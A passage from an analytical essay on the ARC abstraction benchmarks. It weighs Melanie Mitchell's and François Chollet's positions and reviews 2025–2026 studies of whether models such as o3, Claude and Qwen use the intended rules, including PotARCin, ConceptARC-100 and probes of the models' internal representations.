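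CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, needs even less data. For each puzzle, it trains a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone, looking for the most compact description of the grids. It solves 20% of the evaluation set. Small networks can evidently learn something useful from very few tasks, but it is less clear what they learn, since 45% is still below the 49% that the pooled search programs of 2020 achieved on the private set.

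Mitchell also claimed that solving ARC problems "in general" would be a significant step towards humanlike abstraction. Scores of 98.5% on ARC and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 come close to "in general" on any ordinary reading. Either the best models are such a step, which undermines her scepticism about language models, or a program can get these scores without the abstraction she had in mind, which undermines her confidence in ARC as a test. She has to revise at least one of these views as she stated them in 2023.

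### Did she move the goalposts?

There is a serious case that Mitchell changed her standard after o3 did well. In 2023 she recommended ARC and doubted that language models would solve it. When o3 scored well, she objected to its cost and asked whether it had really abstracted. Her 2023 post set no limit on computation, and she listed her three assumptions about training, demonstrations and computation only on the day after o3's result. Her position can also look impossible to refute, if failing ARC's tasks shows that a model can't abstract and solving them shows only that it found some other way.

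Mitchell's best answer is that she held these views before o3 existed. In a 2023 interview with *Communications of the ACM*, she objected to training on tens of thousands of examples, and in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, also from 2023, she objected to searching through hand-written operations. In the summer of 2024, she wrote that she would be disappointed if search turned out to be enough.

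This shows that she did not invent the objections to explain o3 away. The defence is weaker for her objection about computation, which she stressed only after Greenblatt's result, when language models had already begun to do well. Her December post is a good defence against the charge that nothing could refute her, because it named tests that a model could pass, such as variations on a task, variations on a concept, and the same concepts in other domains. Her group had built ConceptARC in 2023 to test variations on a concept.

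Chollet treats creating new tests as part of his method. In 2023 he called ARC the measure of progress towards generality, but after o3 he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can invent new ideas, in early 2027. This policy is consistent, but under it, no score on a single version can establish general intelligence.

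### Does it matter how a model reasons?

AI now does much harder things than grid puzzles. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. One could reasonably ask why it still matters whether such models abstract as people do.

In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Mitchell agreed that training models to reason works. But she said that the text a model writes before answering doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of that text can be removed without harm.

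Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. He suspects that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". In his view, the intermediate text helps the way mumbling to oneself can jog the memory, whatever the words are. He thinks this works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which gives a clear signal to train on.

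Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He said of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that OpenAI had released the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to test his claim. Bubeck also dismissed some of the critical studies as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models, and said it was more productive to discuss what models can do.

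He has a strong point about mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Mitchell accepts something similar for AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody knows what associations it relies on. She is concerned about trust: "You want the right answer for the right reason". This concern applies most when nobody can easily check the answer, because people then have to judge from past successes whether the next one is likely to be right.

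The theorems weaken the comparison with Breakout. A model that solves grid puzzles and also proves new results in mathematics has clearly not just learned one arrangement of pixels. But training can reward correct answers automatically in both areas, so Kambhampati's explanation predicts success in them just as Bubeck's does.

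## Do models that solve these puzzles use the intended abstractions?

Many different rules can produce the same correct grid, so Mitchell and her colleagues asked models to state their rule as well as give the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 test inputs from ConceptARC, the group's 2023 benchmark. The team first released the study in October 2025 and has since revised and retitled it *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

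The team sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect ones. An intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the abstraction the task's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations but uses some other pattern, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The team could compare the models with people because participants in the 2023 study had written down their rules too.

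One task shows a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. A participant wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." o3, which received the colours as numbers, gave the same rule in programmers' terms. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fits all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test input, but it can differ from the intended rule, as two made-up rows show:

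| Row (illustration only) | Intended rule: middle colour | Claude's rule: second smallest of the rarest values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 2 5 | 2 | 5 |

Each number occurs once, so all three count as the rarest. The second smallest is 5, whatever their order. Like the largest-number rule, Claude's rule depends on the size of the colour codes, so someone looking at the coloured cells couldn't have come up with it.

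### How often the rules were the intended ones

With text input and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got with one guess. For the main analysis of rules, the models could also write and run Python code, which hardly changed o3's score. The last four columns group each solver's correct grids by the kind of rule given with each grid.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
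|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the rules for 19% of people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The 2023 study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers.

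o3's own wrong answers are informative. When it stated the intended rule, the published percentages imply that it got the grid right about 96% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule, it was right only about 55% of the time. Part of this is true by definition, since the intended rule determines which grid counts as correct. But it also means that o3's unintended rules often stopped working as soon as the test input differed from the demonstrations, which is the brittleness that Mitchell had worried about.

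### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A solver whose rule fits the demonstrations has done the task, even if the rule isn't the intended one. Beger and colleagues stress that they don't consider unintended rules incorrect. They have also softened their description of the patterns, from "superficial" in an earlier version of the paper to "less-abstract, often domain-specific" in the latest. They argue that high ARC scores can't show that a model uses humanlike abstractions if it often solves the puzzles without them.

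Whether a rule counts as intended is sometimes debatable. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini proposed erasing magenta cells that touch a black region connected to the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended because it relies on neighbouring cells instead of treating the shape as a container, yet a mathematician might define "outside" in a similar way. Claude gave a clearer example of an unintended rule when it identified the bottom shape in a stack by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which would fail if the bottom shape were denser. Four team members who independently classified 192 rules agreed 85% of the time on average, so judgement affects the exact percentages but probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

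Another problem with the comparison is that people saw coloured pictures while the models read numbers. People given numbers might also notice that one code is larger than another, but nobody has tested this. The group replies that ARC Prize and others had drawn conclusions about abstraction from scores on the same numerical grids. That is a fair defence of its criticism of the scores, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people would choose better rules than models when both see the same thing.

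The models also attempted the tasks as images. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right without tools and 29.2% with them, mainly because the models misjudged grid sizes and object positions. But with tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% but got only 5.8% of the grids right. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues for separating perception from reasoning in ARC-style tests.

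This is why the new title refers to performance and competence. With text, o3's performance, a score of 75.6%, overstated its competence at finding the intended abstractions, because it often reached the right grid by another rule. With images, its performance understated its competence, because it often found the right rule but drew the wrong grid. The image result counts in the models' favor and weakens Mitchell's earlier evidence from GPT-4V, since nobody had scored that model's rules.

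### Can we trust the stated rules?

A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. Mitchell made much the same point about reasoning text to Quanta Magazine, and it applies to her own study too. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid followed the rule stated with it, and more than 90% did for every model.

We can't use that check to tell which rule a model used when two rules give the same grid, as they did for Claude in the middle-colour task. The check is more convincing when the answer is wrong. In a task where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini's stated rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colour codes to break ties. Its grid was wrong but followed that rule. If Gemini had used the intended rule and only described it badly, its grid should have been correct.

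The rules also changed from one run to the next. The team ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, though the overall percentages stayed fairly stable. A model that gives an unintended rule once may well find the intended one on another attempt. The study therefore describes tendencies rather than fixed ways of solving particular tasks.

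### Replacing the numbers with symbols

If models rely on the usual number codes, changing the codes should lower their accuracy. The same paper reports a small test of this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the public evaluation sets of ARC and ARC-AGI-2. The team replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged.

| Test set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
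|---|---|---|
| ARC | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The team suggests that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks, and might also be using numerical shortcuts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted, which fits with the overfitting explanation.

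But a row of punctuation marks may simply be harder for a language model to read. The dispute over Mitchell's altered alphabets raised a similar question. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 no longer meant green, would be a better test because it would break the familiar colour codes without introducing unfamiliar characters. GPT-5.2 also still solved nearly two-thirds of the ARC tasks with symbols, so most of its success didn't depend on seeing digits.

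### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. This is the idea behind *PotARCin*, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell released in September 2026. They adapted it from work on "Potemkin understanding" by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who found cases in which a model could define a concept but not use it. For each of ARC's 400 public training tasks, a model has to do five things, each in a fresh conversation:

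- define the rule by writing a Python program that carries it out;
- classify five pairs of grids according to whether they follow the rule;
- generate a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much;
- invert it, by drawing an input that would lead to a given output.

In the earlier example where one coloured cell fills the whole grid, inverting the rule could mean starting from an all-green grid and drawing a grid with a single green cell. Programs check the answers, so no one has to judge a rule stated in English. The team also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen in training.

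| Model | ARC, correct grid | ARC, all five | ARC, all five if independent | P-ARC, correct grid | P-ARC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |

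On ARC, the share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its output accuracy. This gap doesn't by itself show that models lack the rules, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. Every model passed all five more often than its scores on the individual tests would predict if the tests were independent, because a task that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

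A model that takes more tests has more chances to fail, so the team tried to separate that effect from real gaps in understanding. It took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave the model five more tests per trial. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with one test of each kind and in 20.2% of trials with five tests of the same kind. This suggests that varied tests expose some failures that repetition misses, but the difference is small and comes from one model. It also nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when the team leaves out the test that asks for new pairs.

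In a second check, the team looked at cases where a model had written a program that solved all of a task's original examples. On ARC, the program's output matched the model's answer to another test 99.1% of the time when that answer was correct, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. The team concludes that a model's answers often contradict a rule it has stated correctly.

The 21.1% figure is less surprising than it looks, since a correct program should disagree with nearly any wrong answer. The frequency of wrong answers matters more. By the paper's counts, they occurred in about 9% of these cases on ARC and 24% on P-ARC. So a model that could write the rule as a program usually used it correctly on familiar tasks, but made many more errors on new ones. Some of those errors may come from the use of separate conversations, since a model can infer a different rule in each. That would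 still be a weakness, but a different one from knowing a rule and failing to use it.

P-ARC provides the better evidence against the models. Even their ordinary output accuracy fell to between 17% and 64%, and none passed all five tests on more than 8% of tasks. They were especially bad at spotting mistakes that people had made or designed, accepting between 47% and 71% of them as valid. But P-ARC's tasks are probably harder than the original ARC's, so unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause of the low scores. The team checked that at least one colleague could solve each task, but nobody has measured how people do on the five tests, so we can't say how far the models fall short of human understanding.

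### One right answer out of ten

ConceptARC has only three test inputs per task, which makes it hard to tell whether a model found a general rule or one that happens to work on those inputs. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote software that builds new tasks from three parts: a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action to perform on the selection. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each of the original 16 concepts and ten test inputs per task. Beger and Yi also worked on this project, so it isn't fully independent of the other studies.

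The best openly available model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%. The model is clearly unreliable, but its grasp of the rule may not be the problem. A model that knew the rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would still get all ten right on only 35% of tasks. People make drawing errors too, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

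Faulty tasks probably don't explain the result. The team reviewed all 1,600 tasks by hand and fixed the 6% that had inconsistent or ambiguous rules. Between them, the models solved all ten inputs on 69% of tasks, far more than Qwen did alone.

The team trained a small network from scratch on the three demonstrations of each task, and it fully solved 2% of the tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, it fully solved 58%, more than any of the language models. The network could represent many of the rules but needed more examples to find them.

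### Looking inside the models

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how models represent the tasks internally, which avoids relying on a model's descriptions of itself. They recorded Qwen's internal activity just after the third demonstration and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for each task. They then measured how often two tasks with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar representations than two tasks with different actions. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

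In Qwen's early layers, tasks with similar layouts were grouped together. In later layers the action mattered most, and its figure peaked at 73.4%. That figure was still 71.6% when the team compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, while a measure based on the grids' visible features reached about 60%. The team concludes that models form shared abstractions of operations that carry over between quite different tasks.

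This is the best evidence in the four experiments that a model has something like a general concept of moving or recolouring, but the evidence is weaker for the concepts Mitchell cares about. At the same layer, the figure was 64.5% for ConceptARC's own concepts and 57.7% for how the objects were selected, which is where the puzzles mostly use ideas such as "inside" and "above".

The evidence is also correlational, as the team acknowledges, because nobody has shown that Qwen uses these groupings to solve the tasks. The small network shows that a model can group tasks by action without being able to solve most of them. With three demonstrations per task, its representations grouped tasks by action at 86.2%, even more clearly than Qwen's, but it got only 17.6% of the test inputs right.

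### Would the strongest models do better?

None of these experiments tested the best models of late 2026, and most limited how long the models could reason. Beger and colleagues used o3 at low and medium effort, and *PotARCin* mostly used low effort. When *PotARCin* ran Claude Opus 4.6 with no thinking budget, the share of ARC tasks on which it passed all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, so a larger budget might well have raised the other models' scores.

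No published study appears to have repeated the analysis of stated rules on a newer model. The closest evidence comes from *Continual-ARC* (2026), for which Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote 116 new ARC-style rules, each with four test inputs. Opus 5.5, working at maximum effort, solved 450 of the 464 inputs, so it got all four right for at least 102 of the 116 rules. This suggests much better consistency than Qwen's, though on different tasks and with fewer inputs for each. But the same model wrote the rules, which may have made them easier for it, and the test scored only its answers.
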